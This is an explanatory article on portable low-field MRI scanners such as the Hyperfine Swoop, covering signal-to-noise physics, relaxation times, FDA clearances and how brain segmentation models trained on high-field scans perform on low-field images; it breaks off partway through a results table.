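# Portable low-field MRI and AI models trained on high-field scans

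## Portable MRI scanners and the models trained on hospital scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a magnet and radio waves, rather than X-rays, to make pictures of soft tissue, especially the brain. Most hospital scanners have a magnetic field strength of 1.5 to 3 tesla. Their magnets usually need liquid helium cooling and a shielded room, so the patient has to travel to the scanner. Since about 2020, doctors have also been able to use scanners that roll to the bedside. The best known is the Swoop, from the American company Hyperfine, which images the head at 64 millitesla (0.064 tesla), about 1/47 the field strength of a 3-tesla scanner. Here, "ultra-low field" means below 0.1 tesla and "high field" means 1.5 to 3 tesla.

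A weaker magnet gives a weaker signal, so the images are noisier, coarser and somewhat different in contrast. Engineers try to make up part of the difference with machine learning, but most brain-imaging models were trained on high-field scans because the large research collections consist of them. UK Biobank, for instance, has scanned tens of thousands of British volunteers at 3 tesla, and no collection of that size exists for portable scanners. A model therefore has to work on images unlike its training data, or another model has to make the images look more like high-field scans first. In the second case, a doctor needs to know whether the extra detail came from the patient or from the model.

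### How MRI makes an image

The brain is mostly water, and every water molecule has two hydrogen nuclei that act as tiny magnets. Inside the scanner, slightly more of them point along the main field than against it, and MRI works with that small excess. The nuclei also precess, meaning they turn around the direction of the field like a leaning top, at a rate proportional to the field's strength. Hydrogen nuclei precess about 42.6 million times a second per tesla, or 128 megahertz at 3 tesla and only 2.7 megahertz on the Swoop.

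A short radio pulse at that frequency tips the excess magnetisation sideways. As the magnetisation keeps turning, it induces a small voltage in a coil around the head, and this voltage is the signal. The signal comes from the whole head at once, so to locate its sources the scanner switches on extra coils, called gradient coils, which make the field a little stronger on one side of the head than on the other. Nuclei in different places then turn at different rates, and the computer can calculate their positions from rate and timing.

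Each measurement an MRI scanner makes gives the strength of one pattern of stripes across the head, not the brightness of one point in the image. The full set of measurements is called k-space. Broad stripes sit near the centre of k-space and carry the overall brightness and large shapes, while fine stripes lie further out and carry edges and small structures. Computing the image from k-space is called reconstruction, and it uses a Fourier transform to add the stripes back together. This matters for AI because a scanner that stops at a certain stripe width has measured nothing finer, so any finer detail in the image has to come from another scan or from assumptions about how brains usually look.

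An operator can produce images that show different properties of tissue by changing the pulse sequence, which is the timing of the pulses and gradients. After a pulse, the magnetisation grows back along the field over a time called T1, while the sideways signal decays over a time called T2. Both times vary from tissue to tissue.

- T1-weighted images show anatomy. In adults white matter is bright, grey matter darker and the fluid around the brain nearly black, which is why most software that measures brain structures works on them.
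- T2-weighted images make water bright, so swelling and many kinds of damage stand out, but so does the normal fluid.
- FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is a T2-weighted scan with an extra pulse that silences the normal fluid. Damage next to the fluid-filled ventricles then becomes much easier to spot, as in multiple sclerosis.
- Diffusion-weighted images respond to how freely water molecules move about. In a fresh stroke the cells swell and water moves less, and the area lights up. A computed map, the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), helps a reader to tell true restriction of movement from tissue that is merely bright on T2.

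### The Swoop

The Swoop scans only the head. It has a permanent magnet, so it needs neither helium nor power to maintain its field. According to Hyperfine's *AI-Powered Portable MRI System Specification Summary*, it weighs about 1,400 pounds (635 kilograms), draws at most 900 watts and plugs into a standard wall outlet. An operator drives it to the bed with a joystick and runs the scan from a tablet.

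Hyperfine's portable scanner, the Swoop, produces lower-resolution images than high-field scanners. Each voxel in an MRI image gives a single value for a small block of tissue. Research scans at 3 tesla commonly use voxels that are one-millimetre cubes. The Swoop's standard T1-weighted scan uses voxels of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 millimetres, so each one averages almost thirteen times as much tissue. The brain's cortex is about two to four millimetres thick, so a single voxel can easily contain grey matter, white matter and fluid. The table shows the sequences Hyperfine lists for software version 9.0, and the last column gives voxel volumes calculated from the dimensions.

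| Sequence | Scan time (min:s) | Voxel (mm) | Voxel volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (standard) | 4:10 | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 | 12.8 |
| T1 (grey/white) | 5:10 | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 | 12.8 |
| T2 | 6:00 | 1.3 × 1.3 × 5 | 8.5 |
| T2 (fast) | 2:30 | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 | 12.8 |
| FLAIR | 7:10 | 1.7 × 1.7 × 5 | 14.5 |
| Diffusion | 8:00 | 2.4 × 2.4 × 6 | 34.6 |

One scan each of standard T1, T2, FLAIR and diffusion takes about 25 minutes.

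These figures have changed over the years and are changing again. The first clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is usually dated to 2020, although *Hyperfine, Inc*, a third-party list of the company's clearances, starts only in 2021. That list has thirteen clearances up to December 2025, most of them for new versions of the same machine. FDA cleared the next-generation scanner on 30 May 2025, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K250236*, a copy of the agency's record. Hyperfine (2025) reported that the first units went to US hospitals within weeks. The business is still small, with eight scanners sold in that quarter, up from six in the quarter before.

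The new model has nearly the same field strength as the older one. FDA (2026) lists 63.3 millitesla for the older model, with a tolerance of 2, and a nominal 64.9 for the newer one in its file on the latest clearance. The larger changes are a wider opening (36 inches instead of 24) and stronger gradients, up to 66 millitesla per metre along one axis, compared with 39 on the older model. Hyperfine then obtained the marks that allow sale in Europe and Britain, and Hyperfine (2026) announced the European launch on 1 July 2026.

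The clearance of 19 August 2026 covers software that adds isotropic sequences, meaning scans with the same resolution in every direction instead of thick slices. Hyperfine (2026) singled out the T1 version and planned to start the US rollout in September. Neither FDA nor the company gave a voxel size for it. Thinner slices would remove one of the main obstacles to automatic measurement, but smaller voxels contain less signal. Almost all published research on the Swoop used earlier software. Swoop images from 2021 and 2026 went through quite different processing, so readers should check which version a study used.

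Other portable systems exist, mostly in laboratories. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital built a head scanner around a 6.5-millitesla electromagnet, and teams in Leiden and Hong Kong have built head scanners that use permanent magnets with fields near 50 millitesla. Some hospitals also rent conventional 1.5-tesla or 3-tesla scanners in trailers, but these can't be used at the bedside.

### What the scanner is cleared for

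FDA cleared the portable scanner only for imaging the internal structure of the head "where full diagnostic examination is not clinically practical". When a trained physician interprets them, the images provide information that "can be useful in determining a diagnosis". The scanner may be used on patients of any age from birth, in a professional health care facility such as an emergency room, intensive care unit or outpatient centre.

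The Swoop is therefore cleared as a second choice for when the first is unavailable, on the assumption that a physician will read its images. Hyperfine makes a bolder claim in its marketing, writing in its specification sheet that its reconstruction software, Optive AI, can "support confident diagnoses at the point of care".

The FDA cleared the Swoop through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For the August 2026 software, the comparison device was the previous version of the Swoop, and the agency decided 22 days after it received the application. This is a reasonable way to review an update, but it doesn't test whether doctors who use the scanner reach the right diagnosis more often.

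The cleared use does not yet include contrast agents, but Hyperfine wants to add them. The usual agents contain gadolinium, which shortens T1, so tissue that takes them up appears bright on T1-weighted images. The blood-brain barrier normally keeps the agents inside the vessels, but they leak into the tissue where a tumour, an abscess or inflammation has damaged the barrier. Hyperfine enrolled the first patient in its contrast study in January 2026 and planned for about 70 at several US sites (Hyperfine, 2026). All three endpoints concern how lesions look in the images, so a good result would show that contrast makes lesions more visible at 64 millitesla, but not that it leads to correct diagnoses.

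Later in 2026 Hyperfine announced that enrolment was complete and that it would submit a 510(k) application by the end of the year. Clearance would expand the Swoop's cleared use for the first time. In its notice for an investor conference on 3 December 2026, Hyperfine still gave the original cleared use and did not mention a contrast application.

### Where AI enters

Machine learning can act on a portable scan at three points, and the risks differ between them.

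The earliest stage at which deep learning can be applied is reconstruction, inside the scanner, where the software has the raw k-space data and can compare its output with what the coil recorded. The Swoop already uses deep learning to reconstruct T1-weighted, T2-weighted, FLAIR and diffusion images, according to the FDA. A physician who opens a current Swoop scan is therefore looking at the output of a neural network even if no further software has been added.

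The next step is enhancement, which makes the finished image sharper or more like a high-field one. Researchers usually do this on a separate computer after the scan. An enhancement model typically has access only to the image, not to k-space. It fills gaps using a prior, which is what it has learned about how brains usually look. A good prior can restore a blurred boundary to its proper place, but it can also produce a realistic boundary that the patient does not have. The literature calls such invented detail "hallucination".

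The last category is analysis, which produces a measurement or a judgement about the image. In segmentation, the most common form, software labels every voxel as hippocampus, ventricle, white matter and so on. Volumetry then adds up the labelled voxels to get the size of each structure, which a neurologist might use to follow shrinkage in dementia. Other models estimate the probability of a stroke or a bleed. An analysis model does not change the image, so a reader can at least overlay its labels on the scan and check whether they fit.

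All three may act on the same scan. If a clinic wants the volume of a patient's hippocampus, the scanner's network removes noise, an enhancement model turns 5-millimetre slices into 1-millimetre ones, and a segmentation program counts the voxels in the hippocampus. If the original scan is too blurred to show the size of the hippocampus and the enhancement model therefore draws an average one, the segmentation program will measure that average hippocampus quite accurately, and the reported volume will not reveal the problem.

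### Acquisition shift and other kinds of shift

A model tends to do worse on data that differ from its training data. One of several such differences is acquisition shift, a change in how the images are made. If a volunteer has a 3-tesla scan in the morning and a Swoop scan in the afternoon, the brain and any disease in it are the same, so if a segmentation program gives two different volumes, the cause lies in the scanners or in the software that handles their images.

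A change in patients is a separate problem from a change in scanner. A model trained on scans of 60-year-olds will perform poorly on a newborn's scan, even one from the same 3-tesla machine. In the first months of life, much of the white matter has not yet acquired its fatty insulation (myelin), and it appears darker than grey matter on T1-weighted images, the reverse of the adult pattern. A better scanner would not correct this, because the reversed contrast comes from the infant's brain.

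A change in how common a disease is can mislead users even if the images and the patients with the disease stay the same. If a stroke detector catches 90% of strokes and correctly passes 90% of scans without one, nine in ten of its alarms are right in a test set where half the scans show a stroke. In an emergency department where one scan in twenty shows a stroke, only about a third of the same detector's alarms are right (4.5 true alarms against 9.5 false ones per hundred scans). Sharper images would help only if they improved those two 90% figures. Staff need to know the new rate of disease to interpret the alarms correctly.

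Portable scanners tend to change the patients as well as the field strength. Intensive care patients are sicker than research volunteers, many cannot lie still, and bleeding or swelling is far more common among them. When a model trained on a research collection fails on their Swoop scans, the field strength is only one possible cause. The best way to isolate the effect of acquisition is to scan the same person on a low-field and a high-field machine within a short time, so that each patient serves as their own comparison. These paired scans are limited because patients who can travel to a 3-tesla scanner are often not the ones the portable scanner was built for.

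## Signal, resolution and contrast at 64 millitesla

The main drawback of a weak magnet is a lower signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the measured signal divided by that of the random noise. The Swoop's designers recovered part of the lost SNR by using larger voxels. The original loss is hard to estimate because the noise comes partly from the patient and partly from the scanner's own coil, and noise from these two sources changes with field strength at different rates.

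### How SNR depends on the field

The signal grows with the square of the main field, B0, because two effects multiply. The excess of hydrogen nuclei aligned with the field is proportional to B0. The nuclei also precess at a rate proportional to B0, and by Faraday's law faster precession induces a larger voltage in the coil.

The noise is a random voltage. Every electrical resistance produces one, because heat keeps its charges moving, and the voltage grows with the square root of the resistance. The coil has a resistance, and so does the patient, whose body conducts electricity. Marques, Simonis and Webb (2019), in *Low-field MRI*, worked out how each of them changes with the field:

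- In the coil, current at higher frequencies crowds into a thin layer at the surface of the wire. The resistance therefore rises with the square root of B0 and the noise with its fourth root. If all the noise came from the coil, SNR would grow as B0² divided by B0^(1/4), which is B0^(7/4).
- In the body, the resistance rises as B0² and the noise as B0. If all the noise came from the body, SNR would grow in simple proportion to B0.

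Many papers quote an exponent of 3/2 instead. Marques and colleagues used it for fields between 0.25 and 1 tesla, where they judged that the coil and the body might contribute about equal noise. Shimron, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Low-field MRI*, used the same exponent for work at fields as low as 6.5 millitesla, far below that range. O'Reilly and Webb (2021), in *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue*, preferred 7/4 for fields below 0.1 tesla, because coil noise dominates there.

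A 3-tesla scanner has 46.9 times the field of the Swoop, so the Swoop's SNR is lower by a factor of about 47 under the linear law, 321 under the 3/2 law and 840 under the 7/4 law. These are rough bounds, since no single exponent holds over the whole range of fields. At 3 tesla most of the noise comes from the body, while at 64 millitesla a large part comes from the coil. A better estimate adds the two noise sources together at each field. If the two sources are equal at some field between 0.25 and 1 tesla, as Marques and colleagues thought plausible, the loss is between about 140-fold and 340-fold.

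Some of that loss is recoverable because nuclei return to equilibrium faster at low field, which lets the scanner repeat its measurements sooner. When Marques and colleagues optimised the timing of a simple sequence for each field strength, the useful contrast between grey and white matter fell roughly in proportion to B0 (fitted exponents between 0.90 and 1.04), although they had started from the 3/2 law. This result probably overstates how well a portable scanner would perform. Part of the gain came from recording each echo for longer, which lets in less noise but needs a more uniform magnetic field than small permanent magnets provide.

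### Paying with voxel size and scan time

For a given scanner and sequence, SNR is proportional to voxel volume times the square root of scan time. Doubling the voxel volume doubles the signal without adding noise. Repeating the scan also doubles the total signal, but the noise grows by a factor of 1.4 because it is random and partly cancels. Doubling the SNR through scan time alone therefore requires scanning for four times as long.

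The Swoop's standard T1-weighted voxel of 12.8 cubic millimetres recovers a factor of 12.8 in SNR compared with a one-millimetre cube at 3 tesla. The table shows the remaining SNR gap and how much longer the scan would have to be to close it. The last column gives the side of the cubic voxel that would match the SNR of a one-millimetre cube at 3 tesla at the same scan time.

| SNR grows as | Loss from 3 T to 64 mT | Loss left with 12.8 mm³ voxels | Scan time needed to close the gap | Matching voxel in equal time |
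|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (body noise only) | 47 | 3.7 | 13 times | 3.6 mm cube |
| B0^(3/2) (often quoted) | 321 | 25 | 630 times | 6.8 mm cube |
| B0^(7/4) (coil noise only) | 840 | 66 | 4,300 times | 9.4 mm cube |

A five-minute scan at 3 tesla would thus take a little over an hour under the linear law and more than two days under the 3/2 law. Neither is practical at a bedside, so Swoop images stay noisier than 3-tesla images even with thick slices. Smaller reductions in field also lengthen scans. Marques and colleagues calculated how long a nine-minute brain scan with 1.2-millimetre cubes at 1.5 tesla would take at 0.5 tesla. Their formula gives 81 minutes under the linear law (printed as 91 in the paper) and 243 minutes under the 3/2 law. Keeping the scan to nine minutes would require 1.7-millimetre cubes.

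Researchers working at low field accept larger voxels and longer scans to get enough signal. The 6.5-millitesla scanner that Shimron and colleagues used had voxels of 2.5 × 3.5 × 8 millimetres, or 70 cubic millimetres, and repeated each measurement 48 times. Going by the sequence timings, a full scan takes about 33 minutes.

Measuring less data and using software to estimate the rest shortens the scan. Jordanova, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *In vivo quantitative MRI*, mapped T1 on a Swoop with voxels of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 millimetres in 59 minutes. Lena, Padormo and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of rapid T1 mapping of brain tissues*, cut the time to 10.8 minutes by using larger voxels and recording only a quarter of k-space. Their software estimated the missing data by assuming that six images of the same brain, taken at different delays, share most of their structure.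 This assumption is mild and uses no data from other patients. Learned denoising goes further by using a prior. *High-resolution ultra-low-field MRI with SNRAware denoising* (2026) used it to aim for the nominal resolution of clinical 3-tesla scans on an 88-millitesla scanner.

### Relaxation times and tissue contrast

Even a noise-free image at 64 millitesla would not look like a 3-tesla image, because T1, the time constant for magnetisation to recover, depends on field strength. Recovery is fastest when the surrounding molecules tumble at close to the precession frequency. Water bound to proteins and membranes tumbles slowly, so its T1 is much shorter at 64 millitesla (2.7 megahertz) than at 3 tesla (128 megahertz). The fluid around the brain is nearly free water, so its T1 hardly changes with field strength.

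The table gives T1 values from healthy adults. O'Reilly and Webb quote the 3-tesla values from earlier work.

| Measurement | White matter T1 (ms) | Grey matter T1 (ms) | Grey ÷ white | Fluid T1 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mT, O'Reilly and Webb | 275 | 327 | 1.19 | 3,695 |
| 64 mT, Lena and colleagues | 290 | 332 | 1.14 | – |
| 64 mT, Jordanova and colleagues, regions drawn by hand | 254 | 377 | 1.48 | 2,073 |
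| 64 mT, Jordanova and colleagues, automatic regions | 294 | 460 | 1.56 | 1,854 |
| 3 T, quoted by O'Reilly and Webb | 832 | 1,331 | 1.60 | – |

Every measurement puts T1 in the brain at a third or less of its 3-tesla value. Studies differ on how far apart grey and white matter are, which determines the contrast of a T1-weighted image. Jordanova and colleagues drew regions of two voxels by two in places that already looked different, which can exaggerate the gap. Their automatic method sorted voxels into tissues by T1, the quantity it was meant to measure. Lena and colleagues avoided both problems by outlining the tissues on separate T2-weighted images. They scanned 60 volunteers on identical Swoops at six sites. However, their 22-cubic-millimetre voxels mix grey and white matter, which pulls the two averages together, so the true ratio of grey to white matter T1 is probably somewhat above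 their 1.14.

In an inversion-recovery scan, a pulse turns the magnetisation upside down, and the scanner takes the image while the tissues recover at different speeds. With ideal timing and full recovery between repeats, the calculated difference between grey and white matter is at most 34% of the full signal using the 3-tesla values, 10% using the values from Lena and colleagues, and 29% using those from the hand-drawn regions of Jordanova and colleagues. If Lena and colleagues are right, the maximum difference between the tissues shrinks more than threefold, in addition to the loss of SNR.

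T2 changes much less. O'Reilly and Webb measured 102 milliseconds for both grey and white matter at 50 millitesla and called this similar to values at clinical fields. Jordanova and colleagues measured 81 milliseconds for white matter and 105 for grey matter in hand-drawn regions, but their automatic method could not separate the two. T2-weighted images still show fluid and swelling well, since the T2 of fluid is more than ten times longer, but the border between grey and white matter is fainter.

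FLAIR inverts the magnetisation and takes the image when the signal from cerebrospinal fluid passes through zero. The fluid's T1 stays at several seconds at low field, so this wait can't shrink along with the T1 of brain tissue, which is one reason FLAIR takes longer than the Swoop's T1 and T2 scans. If the scanner repeats the sequence every four seconds, the fluid passes through zero after about 1.5 seconds, using the T1 from O'Reilly and Webb. By then grey and white matter have both regained about 98% of their signal. With the same timings at 3 tesla, grey matter would have regained 39% and white matter 67%. Hospital protocols wait longer, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A 3-tesla FLAIR image therefore contains some T1 contrast that a 64-millitesla image lacks, and a network trained on 3-tesla images has learned a slightly different picture of a normal brain.

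Low-field measurements of large regions are very repeatable. Lena and colleagues scanned one volunteer six times over two months, and the average T1 of the white matter varied by 0.26%. That average covers about 9,000 voxels, so most of the noise cancels. The variation was 1.72% for the caudate, a deep grey-matter structure with about 200 voxels. Low SNR is most harmful when a structure is small or a doctor has to judge a few voxels by eye.

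### Partial volume and thick slices

Voxel size limits the image in a way that averaging cannot repair. A sphere 2 millimetres across has a volume of 4.2 cubic millimetres, about a third of a 12.8-cubic-millimetre voxel. Because the sphere is wider than the voxel's 1.6-millimetre sides, some of it always spills into the neighbours, and even with perfect centring it fills only 29% of the voxel. Partial volume, the mixing of tissues within one voxel, then cuts its contrast to 29% of the true value. A lesion twice as bright as its surroundings would appear 29% brighter, or about 15% brighter in each of two slices if it lay across the boundary between them. On a 3-tesla scan with one-millimetre cubic voxels, a well-placed sphere of this size fills at least one voxel completely and shows its full contrast.

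In diffusion scans, the Swoop's voxel measures 34.6 cubic millimetres, and the same sphere fills only about an eighth of it. Partial volume also distorts measurements of larger structures. In the study by Jordanova and colleagues, a volunteer with a small head had unusually low T1 values for cerebrospinal fluid, probably because small ventricles left few voxels containing only fluid.

The image can be less sharp than the stated voxel size suggests. The Swoop uses fast spin-echo sequences, which record a long train of echoes after each pulse, and each echo supplies a different set of stripes in k-space. In the T2-weighted scans that Lena and colleagues ran, the train had 60 echoes at 6-millisecond intervals. Brain tissue with a T2 of 102 milliseconds has only about 3% of its signal left by the last echo. The last stripes recorded are therefore much weaker than the first, which blurs the image.

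An axial scan with thick slices, such as 5 millimetres, shows fine detail from left to right and from front to back, but little from top to bottom. One remedy is to take axial, coronal and sagittal scans, so that each direction is sharp in two of the three. Lena and colleagues combined three such T2-weighted scans, each taking 2 minutes 9 seconds, into one volume with 1.6-millimetre cubes. *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry* compared several 64-millitesla protocols in 23 healthy adults and reported the best results from three combined T2-weighted scans.

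This kind of sharpening uses real measurements, because the other two scans capture the fine stripes that the axial scan misses. But all three scans miss stripes that are fine in all three directions at once, which make up about 31% of k-space for 1.6-millimetre cubes made from 5-millimetre slices. These stripes carry little of the overall brightness, but they contribute to sharp oblique edges, which are common in the folded cortex. The combined image therefore lacks some fine detail despite its small voxels. In later measurements, the limit for detail specific to the person was around 3 to 4 millimetres.

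### Distortion, interference and motion

The scanner locates signals by their frequency, so it has to know the field at every point. Hospital magnets keep the field uniform to within a few parts per million across the head. In the 50-millitesla Leiden scanner that O'Reilly and Webb used, frequencies in a volunteer's head spread over less than 1 kilohertz out of 2.15 megahertz, so the field could have varied by up to about 470 parts per million.

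The error can shift tissue by millimetres in the image. O'Reilly and Webb recorded a band of 20 kilohertz. If this band spans 20 centimetres of head, every millimetre corresponds to 100 hertz, and tissue whose frequency is off by 500 hertz appears 5 millimetres from its true position. Their magnet also warmed up during the scan, and its frequency typically drifted by 500 hertz over about 45 minutes. They measured the frequency before and after each scan and corrected for the drift.

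The gradient coils also introduce an error, because they produce a small field at right angles to the main field as well as the intended change along it. A sideways field of 4 millitesla increases the total strength of a 64-millitesla field by 0.125 millitesla, but it increases that of a 3-tesla field by less than 0.003 millitesla. Low-field software therefore has to account for this effect, which high-field software can often ignore.

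Much of this distortion is predictable, and the Swoop's software corrects for it. Lena and colleagues computed T1 maps from raw data without these corrections, so they had to align the maps with the scanner's own images. Any remaining distortion matters for volumetry because, unlike noise, it doesn't average out. A structure that appears 3% too long measures 3% too large every time, so repeating the scan won't reveal the error.

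Portable scanners are prone to interference because they work outside the shielded rooms that protect hospital machines. Pumps, monitors and power supplies emit radio waves near 2.7 megahertz, and the patient's body acts as an aerial, carrying them into the coil. Even with a shielding cage around their scanner, O'Reilly and Webb had to cover the volunteer's body with a conductive cloth. The Swoop records the interference separately and subtracts it. Lena and colleagues warn that interference varies between places and over time, although their T1 averages differed by less than 4% between sites. But these were research sites scanning healthy volunteers, and an intensive care bed has more equipment around it.

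The subtraction and other corrections also make the images harder to interpret as measurements. Jordanova and colleagues could not tell how Hyperfine's proprietary steps for handling interference affected the signal decay from which they calculated T2. Their T2 values for fluid were too low in test samples and probably also in people.

Motion is a problem because scans are long. Each point in k-space contributes to the entire image, so when a patient moves halfway through, the two halves of the data come from different head positions and the whole image blurs or shows ghosts. Averaging makes this more likely. So does combining scans from several orientations, and software has to align those scans first.

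### The limits of diffusion imaging

Diffusion imaging has nearly all of these problems. It weakens the signal wherever water moves, so it starts with less signal than other scans. Hospital scanners keep the scan short by reading out a whole slice after a single pulse, but this distorts the image badly in an uneven field. Portable scanners therefore have to build it up over many pulses.

Olchanyi, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Portable Ultra Low-Field Diffusion Tensor Imaging with Bayesian Artifact Correction*, used a Swoop for diffusion tensor imaging, which measures the movement of water in several directions to find out which way white-matter fibres run. The calculation needs at least six directions. They used nine, with 3.5-millimetre cubic voxels, and the scan took 58 minutes. Their 3-tesla comparison used 64 directions and 1.8-millimetre cubic voxels, each with about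 a seventh of the volume.

They also found an error that standard correction software doesn't account for. They scanned a ball filled with a uniform polymer solution, in which water moves equally in all directions, so every image should have looked the same. But smooth bright and dark patches appeared, and their position changed with the direction of the diffusion gradient. When the group ran the directions in reverse order, the patches stayed with their directions, which ruled out gradual warming of the scanner as the main cause. In a brain scan, an uncorrected patch could be mistaken for a real difference in the movement of water. The group wrote software to remove the patches, using an atlas of normal white matter from high-field scans to determine which patterns are plausible. The corrected images therefore depend on prior information from high-field scans even before any enhancement.

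The Swoop's routine eight-minute diffusion scan asks for much less, since it only needs to show whether an area of restricted movement is present.

### What a weak field makes easier

Several risks and nuisances of MRI decrease at lower field, and Marques and colleagues give the scaling rules. The pull on loose metal depends on the field multiplied by how steeply it changes with distance, and the image distortion around a metal implant is proportional to B0. Radio pulses heat the body in proportion to B0², so the same pulses cause about 2,200 times less heating at 64 millitesla than at 3 tesla. Less heating also helps the image, because fast spin-echo sequences use long echo trains with many strong pulses in quick succession, which the heating limit would restrict at high field.

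Gradient coils are also quieter at low field. The loud knocking of a hospital scanner comes from the force that the main field exerts on the current in these coils, and this force is proportional to B0. Marques and colleagues thought the reduced noise especially useful for newborns, whose parents can stay close during the scan. The *Summary from the 2025 International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine workshop* includes a similar list of advantages from a talk by Clarissa Cooley, who added lower weight and power consumption.

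Even a weak field can harm some implants. Hospitals traditionally keep people with pacemakers out of areas where the field exceeds 0.5 millitesla, and the field inside a Swoop is more than a hundred times stronger.

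## High-field segmentation software run directly on low-field scans

A segmentation program can get a volume wrong on a Swoop scan for two reasons. In a reading failure, the scan shows the anatomy but the program can't identify it. For example, a network trained only on T1-weighted images, where fluid is dark, may mislabel the ventricles on a T2-weighted scan, where fluid is bright, even though any radiologist could trace them. In a recording failure, the scanner never captured the anatomy, as when a 2-millimetre lesion is averaged away in a thick, noisy voxel.

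Better training can fix a reading failure, because the information is already in the scan, but not a recording failure, where the network can rely only on its prior. A practical test is to run better software on the same scan. If the error disappears, it was probably a reading failure. If it remains, the cause is still unknown, because software that reads the scan properly may not exist yet.

Khole, Handa and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, estimated the finest detail that 64-millitesla scans record. They aligned each person's 64-millitesla scan with the same person's 3-tesla scan and found the finest scale at which the two still matched. For the T1-weighted scans of eight people in one public dataset, the limit was a half-pitch of 3.2 millimetres, meaning that the narrowest band the two images shared was about that wide. For eleven people in another dataset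 it was 4.8 millimetres, although the group had not validated its method at that scale. Perpendicular to the thick slices, the limit in the first dataset was 5.5 millimetres. These are averages over the whole brain, and sharp, high-contrast edges such as the walls of the ventricles may carry somewhat finer information.

By this measure, the cortex, at two to four millimetres thick, is close to the limit, while the hippocampus as a whole is well within it. Volumes are also easier to measure than fine detail. A voxel half full of fluid has a brightness about halfway between fluid and tissue, so a program that allows for mixing can get the total right without a sharp border. Therefore, when software fails badly on a large or medium-sized structure, the first thing to suspect is a reading failure.

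### What the programs expect

Most research on brain volumes uses a few free programs. FreeSurfer, the most common, labels the deep structures and traces the cortex. Its labelling component, ASEG, has processed about 40,000 UK Biobank scans, according to *Reliability and sensitivity of two whole-brain segmentation approaches included in FreeSurfer*. FSL-FIRST, from another research package, labels only the deep structures. SAMSEG comes with FreeSurfer but uses a different method. Iglesias, Schleicher and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantitative Brain Morphometry of Portable Low-Field-Strength MRI Using Super-Resolution Machine Learning* that such programs usually need voxels of one cubic millimetre, a good signal-to-noise ratio and often a T1-weighted image. They also need the whole brain to be in the picture, and a Swoop scan may meet none of these four requirements.

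**Voxel size.** FreeSurfer aligns the head to a standard space, evens out the brightness, removes everything that isn't brain, labels the white matter and deep structures, and finally traces the cortical surfaces. The order is fixed, so an early mistake spoils the later steps. Resampling a 5-millimetre slice into five thin ones gives the program voxels of the expected size, but the new slices are only blends of the old ones. A typical adult hippocampus, at 4.3 cubic centimetres for one side, fills 4,300 voxels on a one-millimetre scan and about 340 on the Swoop's standard T1 scan, many of which also contain neighbouring tissue.

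Thick slices cause segmentation errors even when the signal is stronger. *UltimateSynth* includes a test on scans taken at 0.3 tesla, nearly five times the field of the Swoop, with 5-millimetre slices. SynthSeg, a network trained on artificial images of randomly varied contrast and resolution, segmented the corpus callosum (the bridge between the hemispheres) as separate pieces and missed parts of the outer edge of the cortex. The test comes from the developers of a competing tool, so it probably doesn't show SynthSeg at its best, but the errors are clear in the images they chose.

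**Contrast.** ASEG relies on models of T1-weighted images, and several newer networks also depend on T1 contrast. FastSurfer, a fast neural version of FreeSurfer, was trained on T1-weighted scans of more than 1,000 people at 1.5 or 3 tesla, with FreeSurfer's output as the labels. *SIAM* (2026), which introduces another segmentation network, notes that FastSurfer does not generalise well to other contrasts. That remark concerns high-field scans, and the gap between those and Swoop scans is far larger than the gap between 1.5 and 3 tesla scans.

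A Swoop scan labelled "T1" can also differ from the T1-weighted images that the programs were designed for. With the scanner software used in *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry* (version 8.6.0), cerebrospinal fluid was not fully dark, and dark gaps appeared where tissue met fluid. The fluid's magnetisation was probably still inverted when the scanner took the image, so it cancelled the tissue signal in voxels containing both. A program that looks for a smooth change from grey tissue to black fluid would find a dark line with a brighter area behind it. Hyperfine has since changed the settings so that the fluid is dark.

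SAMSEG avoids part of this problem because it accepts any MRI contrast, as *Feasibility of detecting atrophy relevant for disability and cognition in multiple sclerosis* explains. It can also use T1- and T2-weighted scans together, but it still needs voxels small enough to separate the tissues.

**Noise.** Programs that sort voxels by brightness need each tissue to form its own group. Noise widens the groups until they overlap, and at 64 millitesla the grey and white matter groups may already be closer together than at high field. Knowledge of normal anatomy helps to some extent. FSL-FIRST fits a learned model of shape and appearance to each deep structure, so when the border is faint, the result depends more on the model and can be a plausible structure in the wrong place.

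If a scan misses part of the brain, any software will underestimate the volume of the structures that are cut off. Alignment to the standard head can also go wrong, which shifts labels even in the part of the brain that was scanned.

### The patients at Massachusetts General Hospital

Iglesias and colleagues tested these programs on 24 patients who came to Massachusetts General Hospital with neurological symptoms between August 2020 and December 2021. All were due for an ordinary high-field scan, and the researchers added a Swoop scan with T1- and T2-weighted images. They excluded 13 patients, five because the Swoop images did not cover the whole cerebrum, three because of severe motion, and five because a large stroke had deformed the brain. The remaining eleven were seven men and four women with a mean age of about 50. Four were diagnosed with stroke, three with dizziness, two with headache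 and two with seizure. Two of the eleven had visible stroke lesions.

The group ran FreeSurfer, SynthSeg, FSL-FIRST and SAMSEG directly on the Swoop scans. They also used their own network, LF-SynthSR, to turn the two Swoop scans into one image resembling a high-field T1-weighted scan with one-millimetre voxels, then labelled that image with SynthSeg. For the reference volumes, they ran SynthSeg on each patient's high-field scan.

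FreeSurfer and SynthSeg gave no usable result on the raw Swoop scans. The table shows how well the other methods' volumes correlated with the reference across the eleven patients. A correlation of 1 means the volumes rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For scale, the second column gives the mean volumes measured at 3 tesla in healthy adults, from Islam, Zhong and colleagues (2025), *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes measured in ultra-low-field MRI*.

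| Structure | Typical volume, both sides (cm³) | FSL-FIRST, raw scan | SAMSEG, raw scan | LF-SynthSR, then SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cerebrum | – | – | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cerebral cortex | 562 | – | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| White matter | 482 | – | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ventricles | 17 (lateral only) | – | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Thalamus | 15.3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
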